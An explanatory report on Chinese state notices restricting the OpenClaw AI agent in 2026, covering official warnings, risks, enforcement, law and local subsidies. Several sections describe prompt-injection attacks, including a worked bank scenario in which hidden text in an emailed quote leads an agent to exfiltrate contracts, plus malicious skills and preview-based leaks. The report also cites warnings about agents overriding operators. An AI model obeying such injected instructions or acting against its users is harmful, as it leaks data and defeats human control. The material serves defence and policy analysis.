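Attributing the notices to the central government is most accurate for the largest banks. Their supervisors are central bodies, so if a regulator wrote to them about OpenClaw, the notice came from the central government in at least that sense. The attribution is less certain for state-owned enterprises, because provinces and cities own many of them and could have sent their own instructions. Reuters did not specify which kind of firm its source was describing. At the agencies, Reuters' source reported a warning and some advice at one workplace, and the agency's own management could have issued both.

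Central bodies probably issued some of the notices. The published evidence does not support the claim by Tom's Hardware and others that the central government as a whole told state bodies to keep OpenClaw off their computers, so "notices to state bodies" is the safer description.

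## Why did the authorities object to OpenClaw on office machines?

Security was the only reason Bloomberg's sources gave for the notices. In a series of warnings between early February and late March 2026, Chinese public bodies said that an agent with wide access to a computer could fall under an outsider's control, leak what it reads or delete files by mistake. They recommended precautions but not a general ban. Most of the warnings came out after the notices had begun to circulate, so they are better evidence of how officials saw OpenClaw that month than of what prompted any particular notice.

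### The published warnings

MIIT issued the first warning on February 5, when its vulnerability platform, NVDB, said that default or badly chosen settings left OpenClaw open to cyberattacks and data leaks. CGTN (2026), the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, reported that NVDB was worried about a program that runs continuously, makes its own decisions and can reach other systems, with "unclear trust boundaries" between them. NVDB urged organisations and individuals to check whether outsiders could reach their installations, close unnecessary access, tighten permissions and passwords, encrypt data and keep audit records. The advice did not single out offices, and it came weeks before the OpenClaw craze in China.

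The March 9 People's Daily interview on the dangers of agents was probably with Wei Liang, a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. Trivium China mentions Wei alongside CNCERT's alert. Managers at state firms tend to read the Party's newspaper for signs of what their superiors want, even though an interview isn't an order.

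CNCERT's alert followed on the evening of March 10. It called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", in China Daily's translation, and warned that an attacker who found any way in could easily take over the whole system. CNCERT told users to isolate and patch the software and not to store passwords and keys in plain text, according to The Hacker News.

On March 11, NVDB followed up with the most detailed advice of the week, its "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) gives the date, and Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) ("MIIT: six dos and six don'ts for using 'lobster'") carries the full Chinese text. NVDB drew up the advice with security companies and agent providers, which had a commercial interest in keeping agents in use. The advice covers offices, software development and maintenance, personal assistance, and financial trading.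 The rule closest to the reported notices is for offices and forbids, in translation, "using unapproved 'lobster' agent terminals on the internal network".

A ban on unapproved agents implies that an organisation can approve some, and the drafters described what an approved installation should look like. It should run on its own section of the network, away from critical systems. The organisation should test it thoroughly beforehand, give it only the permissions it needs and keep complete logs. NVDB even allowed for automated trading, provided that people review the key steps and the system has an emergency stop. It also named Party and government bodies among the users who could run antivirus and other security tools alongside the agent, which suggests that it did not want to bar them from using the agent entirely.

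This rule is very close to the milder notices, which Bloomberg's sources said required approval before use. In an office with no procedure for approving an agent, it would amount to a ban. But NVDB published it on the day the news broke, so the earliest notices could not have been based on it.

The central bank's warning of March 11, which concerned AI in finance generally, is less informative about OpenClaw than NVDB's advice on trading.

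The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, another MIIT body, published a warning for manufacturers on March 12 about agents on the computers that operators use to run a plant. An agent there could ignore an operator's legitimate commands and issue wrong ones, stopping a production line or damaging equipment. The center advised firms to give OpenClaw system-level privileges only in exceptional cases, after a security assessment and approval. It forbade connecting the program directly to an industrial control network. For everything else, it referred firms to NVDB's list.

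The joint guidelines of March 22 come closest to an office ban because they advised against using OpenClaw on everyday work computers. They advised individual users to install it only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, without administrator rights. Cui adds that users should not put any sensitive personal data into it. For cloud companies, the guidelines recommended security assessments and better protection of the servers they rent out.

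### How the risks work

OpenClaw is useful because it can access so much. In an ordinary installation it runs under the user's account, so the operating system treats the agent's commands the same as the user's. If a clerk can open the supplier contracts, so can the agent, and so can anyone who manages to steer it. Office security depends largely on deciding which person may open which file, and it has no separate category for a program acting as that person. With an administrator's account, the agent could also change security settings for everyone who uses the machine.

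Attackers can steer OpenClaw through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text it reads. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, and it has no dependable way to tell a sentence the user wrote from one that a stranger hid in a web page. CNCERT gave the example of a web page with hidden instructions that trick OpenClaw into revealing the system's keys. *Prompt injection*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, acknowledges that emails, attachments and search results "can carry adversarial instructions" even if only the owner can message the agent.

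One obscure route was through OpenClaw's own log files, which early versions read when something went wrong. An outsider could send a message whose text ended up in the log, and the agent might later treat it as an instruction. The project fixed this in mid-February, according to *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* (2026) ("Analysis of OpenClaw's security risks"), in which the Chinese security company Sangfor compiled other researchers' findings.

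Users who install a malicious skill give the attacker access themselves. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 such skills, found by researchers between January 27 and February 1, that posed as cryptocurrency trading bots and social media tools. Their professional-looking documentation persuaded people to download something else. According to Sangfor, the instructions in the largest campaign listed password-stealing software as a "prerequisite", and on Windows it came in a locked archive to get past antivirus scans. NVDB evidently had this trick in mind when it told users to avoid skills that ask them to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password.

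Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, the main collection of skills. Removing a bad skill from the site left it on the machines of people who had already installed it. Estimates of how many skills were bad depend on the definition. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in early February and more than 820 among 10,700 a month later, so the malicious share fell from 12% to 8%. Snyk, another security company, found faults in 37% of the 3,984 skills it examined, but that figure includes careless programming as well as malice, and Snyk confirmed only 76 malicious payloads.

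The control port gives an attacker a more direct way in. OpenClaw's Gateway, the background program that receives the user's messages, listens for commands on port 18789. If it listens only on the machine's internal address, other computers cannot connect to it. If it listens on every address, the machine has a public connection and there is no password check, anyone on the internet can connect. In late January, researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find hundreds of installations exposed this way. He got into several of them and could read months of chats, send messages as their owners and run commands with full administrator rights.

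Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw was open in this way by default. The Ministry of Public Security's centre said on March 13 that the default settings let any outside address connect without authentication. UCAS's *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, also describes authentication as off by default. But a flaw report on GitLab, covering versions up to early February, describes the port as local-only by default. Sangfor attributes the open setting to older versions. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation is local-only, but the ready-made container images, which people often use on servers, are not. Many Chinese users rented a server and installed OpenClaw on it with one click, so the Chinese warnings may describe what investigators commonly found on those servers.

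Limiting the Gateway to local connections did not guarantee safety either. Until a patch on January 29, a malicious web page could steal the token that controls the Gateway by using the victim's browser, which was already inside the firewall. This matters for banks because their staff open web pages, even though their office computers usually can't be reached from the internet.

OpenClaw made any break-in worse by storing passwords and API keys (the codes that programs use to log in to online services) as plain text in the user's home folder. Malware on the machine could copy them, and a stolen key works from anywhere until its owner cancels it. According to Sangfor, the makers of several password-stealing programs had updated them to search OpenClaw's folder. On February 25 the security firm Hudson Rock reported that one such program had taken a user's entire configuration, including the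 keys to every connected service.

Even without an attacker, a model that misreads "clear out the old quotes" may delete the wrong messages with the user's full authority. Liao and Chen reported CNCERT's warning that important information in emails could be lost this way. The Shanghai university's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* adds that such errors are especially common with small or outdated models. The industrial security centre was also concerned that an agent could misunderstand a request and publish confidential production data on the internet.

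### A hostile email at a bank

In 2025 Simon Willison, a British programmer who writes about AI security, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Theft by prompt injection needs all three, because the attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent read private data and send it out. OpenClaw on an office computer has all three in everyday use. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes an agent that researches a topic for social media posts. Hidden text in a search result could lead it to read secrets on the machine and publish them in a post.

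Suppose the purchasing clerk works at a bank and asks the agent to compare three emailed supplier quotes. One is from a fraudster posing as a supplier, who has added an instruction below the prices in white text on a white background. It says to find the bank's current supplier contracts and email them to an outside address. The clerk sees an ordinary quote, but OpenClaw searches the mailbox and sends the text of all three messages to the model, including the hidden instruction. If the model treats that instruction as part of the task, it requests a search for the contracts, which OpenClaw can carry out because the clerk's account has access to them. The model then requests an email to the fraudster with the contracts attached.

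NVDB's advice would stop the attack at this point. It told users to require a second confirmation or human approval for important operations, including sending data. OpenClaw would then hold the email and ask the clerk whether to send supplier contracts to an unfamiliar address. The clerk would refuse, because sending them has nothing to do with comparing prices. The model has still followed the hidden text, but the contracts stay inside the bank.

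The safeguard works only if the clerk checks each request, and someone who approves forty a day may approve this one too. Data can also leave without the agent visibly sending it. In February the security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make an agent put confidential data into a web address in its reply to the user. The Hacker News explains that a chat app such as Telegram or Discord would then fetch the address to show a preview, which would deliver the data to the attacker without the user clicking on it. The bank would also have to turn off previews or block connections to unknown sites.

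Narrower access would have stopped the theft earlier, since an agent that could open only the three quotes would have found no contracts. Patching would not have helped, because the attack does not rely on a software flaw. Running the agent in a container would not have helped either if it still had access to the clerk's whole mailbox.

A bank's IT department would have to get all of this right on thousands of computers, including those where employees had installed OpenClaw without telling anyone. Sangfor cites a finding that 22% of monitored companies had such installations, though it doesn't say who monitored them. Some employers probably went further than the published advice because a ban is much easier to explain and check than a list of safe settings.

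### Counting flaws and exposed machines

Estimates of how many OpenClaw installations outsiders could reach range from about 20,000 to 340,000. Besides the counts from Censys and the Ministry of Public Security's centre, these figures circulated in February and March:

| Date (2026) | Who counted | Method | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight | Internet scans over 13 days | over 30,000 |
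| February 9 | SecurityScorecard | Internet scans, results from 82 countries | over 135,000 |
| March 4 | ZoomEye | Installations it could identify in its map of the internet | 63,026 |
| March | Not named | "Public security monitoring data" | over 340,000 |

The first two figures come from Sangfor. The third comes from *openclaw-security*, a guide by Knownsec, the Chinese security company behind ZoomEye, and the last comes from the Shanghai university's notice.

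Rapid growth in installations explains some of the spread between the counts, but not why ZoomEye's March count is less than half of SecurityScorecard's February count. Scanners recognise a program by how it answers on the network, and each company has its own test. One may count every machine that responds, while another leaves out those that ask for a password. Some add up everything they have seen over several weeks, so an installation that moves to a new address can count twice. SecurityScorecard's own figures of 40,214 and 135,000 are more likely a single count and a running total than evidence that 95,000 owners secured their machines. Sangfor dates the lower figure to early March, but Infosecurity Magazine had already reported it in February.

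SecurityScorecard judged that 12,812 of the 135,000 reachable installations, under a tenth, had a flaw that would let an attacker run commands remotely. This smaller number is more useful for judging the danger, because an installation can be reachable without being easy to take over.

Counts of software flaws vary for similar reasons. An audit in late January found 512, eight of them critical, according to the Russian security company Kaspersky. Sangfor's paper gives at least 110 publicly known flaws by February 28, but elsewhere gives a total of just over 80 for early March, counting only those with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known flaw. The industrial security centre also gave a figure of about 80. Knownsec found 245 entries in GitHub's database in March, many of which probably had no CVE number. By May the total had reached 470, and researchers at Texas A&M University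 sorted these flaws by the part of the program they affect. Guofei Gu (2026) reports in *OpenClaw or Open Botnet?* that weaknesses in different parts can combine into serious threats, including ways for an attacker to run commands remotely.

Many people were looking for flaws in OpenClaw, and the project was fixing them quickly, with more than 40 repaired by February 26. The rising count of flaws therefore does not mean the program was becoming less safe. The problem for offices was having to install a new version every few days to keep up.

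### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

The project has since dealt with some of these problems. OpenClaw 2.0 (version 2026.8.1) came out in August after nearly seven weeks without a release. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the release contains about half of all the code contributions the project had ever accepted.

OpenClaw's permissions are now more precise. The release notes, *v2026.8.1*, explain that each approval applies to one exact request, so an attacker cannot get a command approved and then swap in another. Users can limit a session to reading or to a particular workspace, and only administrators can grant full access. Third-party plug-ins must show the permissions they request before installation, and ask again if an update requires more. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer also stops if it would put OpenClaw on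 a network without authentication. This change addresses the most embarrassing of the March complaints.

A new secret store can insert a password into an approved web request without showing it to the model, which reduces what an attacker can steal through prompt injection. But the store does not encrypt passwords on the disk, and malware running under the user's account could presumably still copy them. By default, commands still run directly on the machine, not in a sealed-off environment, and existing sessions keep their old permissions after the upgrade unless someone changes them.

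Prompt injection remains unsolved. OpenClaw now labels text from web searches and other network tools as untrusted before the model reads it, but according to the release notes, hostile material can still influence the model. The new version also lets several people share a session, and its developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) notes that users still have to configure more of the security themselves than they would with a service that a company runs for them. A bank could now build a safer installation with less effort, but an employee who installed the program alone would still have to choose the right settings.

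### Were there other motives?

The authorities may have had reasons that a technical advisory would not mention. The most plausible is that they saw data security as a matter of national security. China's Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the export of data that the state classes as important, and an agent sends much of what it reads to a language model, which may run on a foreign company's servers. CNCERT warned of leaks of core business data and trade secrets in finance and energy. The reported ban on use by military families, if it existed, would also make more sense as a way to protect state secrets than to protect office networks.

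However, neither NVDB's list nor the industrial centre's warning advises on which model to use or where its servers should be. If the main fear had been that data would leave the country, the obvious remedy would have been to recommend a Chinese model, which would also have been popular with Chinese AI companies. The drafters may have left the matter to existing rules on data exports and secrecy. Both texts treat any leak as a danger, whoever receives the data, so national security looks more like a reason to take the technical risks seriously than a separate motive.

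Fear of losing control of the technology is harder to assess, because it can mean two things. Officials clearly worried that an agent would disobey its user. NVDB warned of a runaway agent placing one trading order after another, and the industrial centre warned of one overriding a plant operator. It is less clear that the Party objected to millions of people adopting a powerful program that no Chinese company or ministry controlled, because other parts of the state were promoting it. Local governments in Hefei, Shenzhen and elsewhere offered subsidies for OpenClaw projects. On March 11, according to an AI-generated digest on Caixin Global's page, the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed computing platform, announced 10 million free tokens for each OpenClaw user. A government that wanted to suppress the program would hardly have subsidized its use, though it could consistently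 want startups to use it and ministries to avoid it.

OpenClaw's foreign origin was probably not MIIT's main objection. Chinese state bodies have spent years replacing foreign software with domestic products, and OpenClaw's Austrian creator, Steinberger, had joined the American company OpenAI only weeks before the notices. But in its first rule, NVDB tells users to download the latest stable version from official channels, which belong to Steinberger's project, and not to use third-party mirrors or old versions. If origin had been the main concern, MIIT would more likely have sent users to Tencent or Alibaba.

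This argument has limits, because NVDB was writing for the general public as well as for state bodies, and its concern was tampering. *MIIT NVDB Warns Against Fake OpenClaw Download Sites and Malware-Infected Installers* describes a later NVDB warning about criminals who set up counterfeit download sites. An official in charge of a ministry's computers could have followed NVDB's advice on security and still preferred a Chinese product. But a Chinese product was not necessarily safer. Qihoo 360, one of the country's best-known security companies, released its own assistant based on OpenClaw in March and accidentally included a private encryption key in the installation package. OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026) explains that the mistake enabled attackers to intercept and alter users' communications.

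## How were the notices enforced?

Almost no public evidence shows how employers enforced the notices. Bloomberg's sources mentioned only security checks, possible removal of the software, a duty to report installed copies and, in some notices, a requirement for prior approval. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters mentioned a deadline, a penalty, an audit programme or a legal basis, and no published report names anyone punished for running OpenClaw on an office computer. Several Chinese universities issued separate rules of their own in the same week, which are the nearest visible parallel.

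### Owning up

The procedure described in The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg story relied on staff admitting what they had installed. This is the quickest way to start, since an IT department can email everyone within an hour but may need weeks to search thousands of computers. Staff who installed OpenClaw before any rule against it had little reason to hide it. But someone who had ignored a warning, or had connected the agent to a mailbox full of contracts, had good reason to delete it quietly, and the employer would then never learn that it needed to replace the passwords and keys the program had stored. A promise not to punish anyone who came forward would have helped, but neither news agency mentions one.

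Bloomberg's sources spoke only of "possible removal", which suggests that some copies could stay after a check. They did not say who carried out the checks, what the criteria were for keeping a copy, or how many copies the checks found. At the government agency where Reuters' source worked, staff had received only advice, so there was no order to enforce.

### Banks, brokerages and trust companies

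Later evidence from the financial sector is mostly anonymous. GMT Eight's *“Lobster” Trio Retreats As Regulators And Brokers Intervene, AI Investment Landscape Shifts* (2026) reports that on March 11 at least 20 brokerages sent staff compliance reminders or notices restricting the installation, use and integration of OpenClaw. It credits the count to Caixin and names none of the firms. Some of them may be private companies, and a "reminder" may be only advice. A restriction on "integration" would cover connecting an agent to a firm's trading or client systems, even if the agent ran on a server elsewhere.

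On the same day, Liao and Chen reported that trading teams at some brokerages were trying out OpenClaw. The two reports are compatible. They could even describe the same firm, if its compliance department had only just discovered what the traders were doing.

Banks could rely more on technical barriers. If a bank's internal network already blocks agents, as banking professionals told Liao and Chen, a copy of OpenClaw on an office computer cannot reach an outside language model and is nearly useless, whether or not the employee obeys a notice. A new ban would then matter mainly for phones and internet-connected computers.

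Financial firms were still writing rules in the autumn. On October 9, Sina's *【信报】信托业紧急“封杀”AI智能体* (2026) ("Trust industry urgently 'bans' AI agents") reported that several trust companies, which manage money and property for clients, had forbidden staff to upload internal files to AI agents. The headline overstates the rule, which restricts uploads rather than banning agents. Unlike a ban on installation, such a rule applies wherever the agent runs. But it is harder to check, because an IT department can search a disk for a program more easily than it can find out which files an employee has uploaded.

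### What the universities ordered

More than a dozen Chinese universities issued notices about OpenClaw between March 9 and 12, according to AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*. AcademicJobs is a recruitment site and dates OpenClaw's launch two months late, so its summaries of individual rules may be unreliable. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS), Peking University and the Shanghai university whose advice drew on CNCERT's advisory published their material on their own websites.

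| University | Kind of rule | What users had to do | Checking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai College of Science and Technology | Ban | Uninstall at once and wipe the data | Scans for violations | AcademicJobs only |
| Wuhan University of Science and Technology | Approval | Get permission for any use, run the agent in isolation, use only listed plug-ins | Full logs, emergency reports | AcademicJobs only |
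| UCAS | Technical checklist | Close the port, switch on authentication, limit permissions, replace keys | Users check their own machines | University website |
| Shanghai university | Advice | Avoid installing it on a main work device | None described | University website |

Zhuhai's rule is the easiest of these to enforce. Every copy is a violation, so the college only has to find them. Wuhan's rule requires more staff and skill, because someone has to judge each request to use the agent and later check that the approved copy still runs as described. But the university then knows who is using the agent and for what, and researchers with a good reason to use it have less incentive to hide it.

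The UCAS checklist leaves compliance almost entirely to users. It tells them to run OpenClaw under a dedicated, low-privilege account and protect it with a random token of at least 32 characters. They must not give it campus passwords, bank details or confidential research data. The university could detect a copy whose port was open to the campus network, but not one whose port was closed, even if the user had given it confidential data.

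The strictest notices Bloomberg reported resemble the Zhuhai rule, though Bloomberg's sources did not mention scans. The milder ones resemble Wuhan's. The advice at the government agency Reuters described was closer to the Shanghai university's.

Other universities set different rules. AcademicJobs reports that Central China Normal University banned installation on office servers on March 9, the day before CNCERT's advisory. Jiangsu Normal University required users to run OpenClaw in a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one) or in the cloud. NTD's *China’s OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* (2026) adds that Nanjing Institute of Technology ordered staff and students to remove OpenClaw from campus systems. NTD was founded by practitioners of Falun Gong, a movement banned in China, and is hostile to the Chinese government, but it cites university notices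 for the claim, which is consistent with other universities' actions.

In March, Peking University both warned about OpenClaw and taught people to use it. On March 10 its computer centre told staff and students never to expose the program to the public internet, and gave them five things to check. The five headings, as given in the university's March bulletin, match those of the UCAS checklist in the same order, so one list was probably modelled on the other, or both had a common source. A week after the warning, a national engineering laboratory held a beginners' talk called "Raise your own lobster, step by step" (translated), which demonstrated how to install the program. The university library held a workshop on using OpenClaw for study and research on March 27. Both events covered the security risks and were consistent with the checklist, but the university could hardly have held either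 under a total ban.

According to the same bulletin, the university's cyberspace office dealt with eight security problems in March. It sent reports on the repairs to the Ministry of Education in seven cases and to the Beijing police in one. The bulletin does not connect any of these problems with OpenClaw, but if a state body had to "notify superiors" about installed copies, it may well have used existing channels like these.

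### How to find and remove a copy

An organisation first needs a list of its computers and the programs on them. Many large employers can get one from management software installed on every machine. For OpenClaw, the search would cover the program itself, its background service and its settings file, openclaw.json. It should also include the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, because a copy installed in January may still use one of them. The search would miss any machine not on the list, such as an old laptop that a team keeps for testing.

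The next check is whether anything on the machine is using port 18789, where the Gateway normally listens. UCAS gives a one-line command for this on Windows, macOS and Linux. If the result shows the address 0.0.0.0, the Gateway is accepting connections from other computers. If it shows 127.0.0.1, only programs on the same machine can connect.

An IT department can also try port 18789 on every machine from a single computer. This is much faster, but it misses every copy with the local-only setting, so a clean network scan is weak evidence that an office has no OpenClaw. Users can also change the port, and Tsinghua University Press warns in a beginner's guide to the program that the default address depends on the version, installation method and settings. For a reliable answer, an IT department has to run its check on each machine.

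Outgoing traffic can also suggest that a computer is running OpenClaw. Unless its model runs locally, OpenClaw has to contact a model company's servers to do anything. According to the Shanghai university's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a feature called the heartbeat also sends requests when nobody is using the software. If the purchasing clerk's computer contacts an AI company at regular intervals all night, the bank's network team has a good reason to check that computer.

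The team should save the agent's logs before deleting anything, because they may be the only record of what it read and sent. The logs may not be conclusive, because OpenClaw's logs are incomplete and may be open to tampering, according to GMT Eight.

The team first removes the background service, because the operating system may otherwise restart it, and then deletes the program, its skills and its stored data. The stored data is easy to forget, but it includes session records and memory files on the disk. The National Internet Finance Association warned that an agent in a financial firm could handle credit records and loan documents, Du reported. According to AcademicJobs, Tsinghua University professor Shen Yang told users that OpenClaw's own uninstaller leaves remnants, and advised them to make a backup, delete the leftovers by hand and withdraw the permissions they had granted.

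The organisation must then replace every password and key the agent could reach, because a thief could still use stolen copies after the program is deleted. Sangfor lists browser cookies among the data OpenClaw can access. A cookie can keep a person logged in to a website, so a stolen one may let a thief in without the password. In the clerk's case, the bank would change the mailbox password, end all open sessions, cancel the key for the language model and disconnect the agent from the chat app. It should do this after removing OpenClaw, or from another computer, because an agent still running could read the new passwords.

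Finally, the team has to repeat the search from time to time, because an employee who wants the agent back can reinstall it in half an hour.

### Phones and rented servers

Each of these steps depends on the employer controlling the machine. When the University of Helsinki (2026) prohibited OpenClaw and similar agents from May 7, it limited the ban to devices that it manages centrally.

Employers usually do not control personal phones. They can refuse to let phones join the office network unless the owners install management software, and they can block known services on that network. However, they cannot see what a phone is doing once its owner switches to mobile data. Bloomberg's sources described a ban limited to phones on the employer's network, which is roughly as far as these measures reach. Reuters' source on the state firms implied that some bans covered personal devices generally,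 and enforcing those would depend on trust or on inspecting people's phones. The reported ban for military families would be even harder to enforce, because the devices are in people's homes and some of the owners are not employees.

Copies on rented servers escape most of the checks for a different reason. Suppose the clerk runs OpenClaw on Tencent's cloud and directs it through WeChat Work from the office. The bank's computer has no OpenClaw program on it, the building has no open port, and the only local traffic is an ordinary-looking chat message. The mail server's records may still reveal this, because they would show a login to the clerk's mailbox from a cloud company's address. But that check also fails if the clerk downloads files and uploads them by hand.

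Restricting accounts would work better against such copies than restricting devices. The bank could allow access to work mail only from approved machines, which would block an agent on a rented server even if no one knew about it.

### What the law could add

Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters ties the notices to a particular law. Three Chinese laws could support such an order, although none of them makes installing an AI agent an offence in itself. They impose duties mainly on organisations.

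The Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to almost any organisation that runs a network. Such an organisation must adopt internal security rules, put someone in charge of them, protect the network against intrusion and keep network logs for at least six months. The logs would let a bank check for OpenClaw traffic from before the notices. If an organisation neglects these duties, regulators can order it to correct the problem, issue a warning and impose a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $7,000). The fine can reach 500,000 yuan if the organisation refuses to comply or its neglect causes harm, and regulators can fine responsible managers personally. The maximum fine of 10 million yuan is for disasters, such as a failure that disables the main functions of critical infrastructure.

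The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to protect data at every stage of its use, watch for risks and deal with any flaws they find. Fines start at 50,000 yuan. After a large leak, they can reach 2 million yuan, and regulators can also suspend the business. Even without a leak, regulators who see a substantial risk can summon an organisation's managers and require changes. Some banks reportedly received alerts asking them to review their use of OpenClaw and close its security holes. Regulators could have used this power to issue those alerts, but nobody has said that they did.

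Government agencies do not face these fines. Under both laws, a higher authority can order an agency to correct its failings, and the officials responsible face disciplinary sanctions. An official who ignored a notice about OpenClaw would risk these sanctions if data then leaked.

The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, applies more directly to individuals. A person who connects a classified computer to the internet can face discipline even if no secret gets out, and serious leaks are crimes. The law also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", meaning unclassified information whose disclosure would do some harm. That category matters more for OpenClaw, because an agent on an ordinary office computer might send an unclassified draft policy or list of officials to an outside model.

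An employee at a bank or state firm who broke a ban without causing a leak would probably be at greater risk of punishment by the employer than under any of these laws. China's Labour Contract Law allows an employer to dismiss someone for seriously breaking its rules, if it has told staff what they are. One forbidden installation might not count as serious, particularly if the employee reported it. A bank that had only advised staff against installing OpenClaw would struggle to show that an employee who installed it had broken a rule.

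## Did the notices slow OpenClaw in China?

The notices probably didn't slow OpenClaw much in China as a whole. Local governments kept offering money for OpenClaw projects, Chinese technology companies kept launching their own versions, and weekly downloads worldwide peaked in mid-March, around the time the news broke or shortly after. Interest collapsed later in the spring, but the Chinese press mostly blames the program's difficulty, its cost and better rivals. Nobody has published usage figures for the state offices where the notices applied.

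### Local subsidies

While the notices were circulating, several city districts were competing for people who build on OpenClaw. The best-known offer was a ten-article draft from the government of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, titled *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* ("Measures to support OpenClaw and one-person companies"). Huanqiu describes a one-person company as a startup whose founder handles everything from development to marketing alone, with AI doing much of the work.

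The draft sets two limits of 2 million yuan ($290,000), the figure most news reports quoted. A developer could receive up to that amount for contributing key code to a major international community, publishing skills useful to Longgang's industries, or connecting OpenClaw to robots and similar devices. A company could receive up to the same amount each year in "digital employee" vouchers, which would cover up to 40% of what it spends on an OpenClaw system. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* gives a higher figure of 10 million yuan, but the draft offers that sum as equity investment rather than a simple grant.

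| Place | Date (2026) | Status | Main offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxi National Hi-tech District | March 9 | Draft | Up to 5 million yuan |
| Longhua, Shenzhen | March 10 | Draft | Up to 20 million yuan for key AI agent projects |
| Longgang, Shenzhen | Comments until April 6 | Draft | Up to 2 million yuan in subsidies, or 10 million in equity |
| Qixia, Nanjing | March 11 | Issued | Free installation and computing power |
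| Qianhai, Shenzhen | Undated | Not marked as a draft | Free trial of a platform that includes OpenClaw |

The Wuxi figure comes from Shenzhen Government Online, which adds that the district's twelve measures also covered compliance. Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026) describes support for agents in general. Qi's *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (2026), in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, says that Hefei, in Anhui province, also had a policy for "raising lobsters".

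### The "AI plus" plan

Longgang's draft says it implements "AI plus", the national campaign to use AI throughout the economy. Reuters found the same justification in the other local subsidy policies. The Shenzhen health commission's research centre also ran its OpenClaw training session as part of an "AI plus" push in healthcare.

The campaign grew out of "Internet plus", an earlier policy that urged every industry to go online. The State Council's August 2025 plan set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Global Voices reports that China's new five-year plan, released in early March 2026, again made "AI plus" the route to leadership in AI by 2030.

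The State Council's plan came out three months before the first version of OpenClaw, so the central government had not asked anyone to promote it, and local officials chose it themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations describes them as competing to show support for priority technologies, and in early March nothing in AI was more visible than OpenClaw.

The State Council's plan calls for more AI in six areas, including government work, but it also calls for security. An official in Futian who commissioned an OpenClaw agent for civil servants could therefore cite national policy, and so could a colleague in the next district who kept the program off office computers.

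### What changed after March 11

There are no reports of a local government withdrawing its subsidies because of the notices. GMT8 Press' *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026) reported two new sets of measures on the day news of the notices broke. Officials had presumably prepared the measures earlier, but did not withdraw them. Nearly two weeks later, Qi still cited Hefei's and Shenzhen's policies as current in an article otherwise about OpenClaw's dangers.

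Policies that a government definitely adopted after the news are harder to find. Longgang District's draft measures give 2026 as the year they take effect but leave the day and month blank, and no final version seems to have appeared. The district may have reconsidered because of security concerns, lost interest as the craze passed, or moved the money into a broader programme for AI startups.

In Qianhai, a special economic zone in Shenzhen, the local authority (前海管理局) promises startups up to three months' free use of a platform that combines OpenClaw installation with access to leading language models. The promise appears in *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* ("Supporting measures for Qianhai's one-person company communities"), which does not read like a draft. But the document is undated and could be from before the notices, so it does not show that official support continued after them.

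Futian's agent for civil servants also seems to have continued after the news, at least at first, since the city government's website was still promoting it on March 13. Around the same time, a supplier of such "digital employees" said that government departments across the country were asking for its products. This was a sales pitch, but the supplier would have had little reason to make it if its customers had just learned that they could not buy the products.

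### A contradiction or a consistent policy?

Tom's Hardware called it curious that restrictions and subsidies existed side by side, and the two did partly conflict. Longgang's draft offers awards of up to 1 million yuan for model OpenClaw projects and lists "smart government" among the eligible fields. It also offers vouchers to companies and does not exclude state-owned ones. On paper, a state-owned manufacturer in Longgang could have claimed 40% of the cost of an OpenClaw system that regulators had told it not to deploy.

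But most of the money was for private startups, while the notices concerned state employees' devices. A government can promote a technology in business and keep it off its own sensitive machines without contradicting itself. Reuters interpreted the curbs in roughly this way, attributing them to a leadership that wanted growth from AI but was wary of leaks.

Tom's Hardware reported that two other central bodies took a similar position that week. The central bank called for a "proactive yet prudent" approach to AI in finance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the research institute under MIIT, said it would start testing OpenClaw and similar agents against trustworthiness standards in late March, which suggests that the ministry did not want to get rid of the software.

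China's policy is better read as consistent, though it did not neatly separate business from the state. Futian's government and the health commission's centre are both public bodies, and both were using or teaching OpenClaw. Both cases fit if the policy allowed approved systems but restricted software that staff installed themselves, as the milder notices implied.

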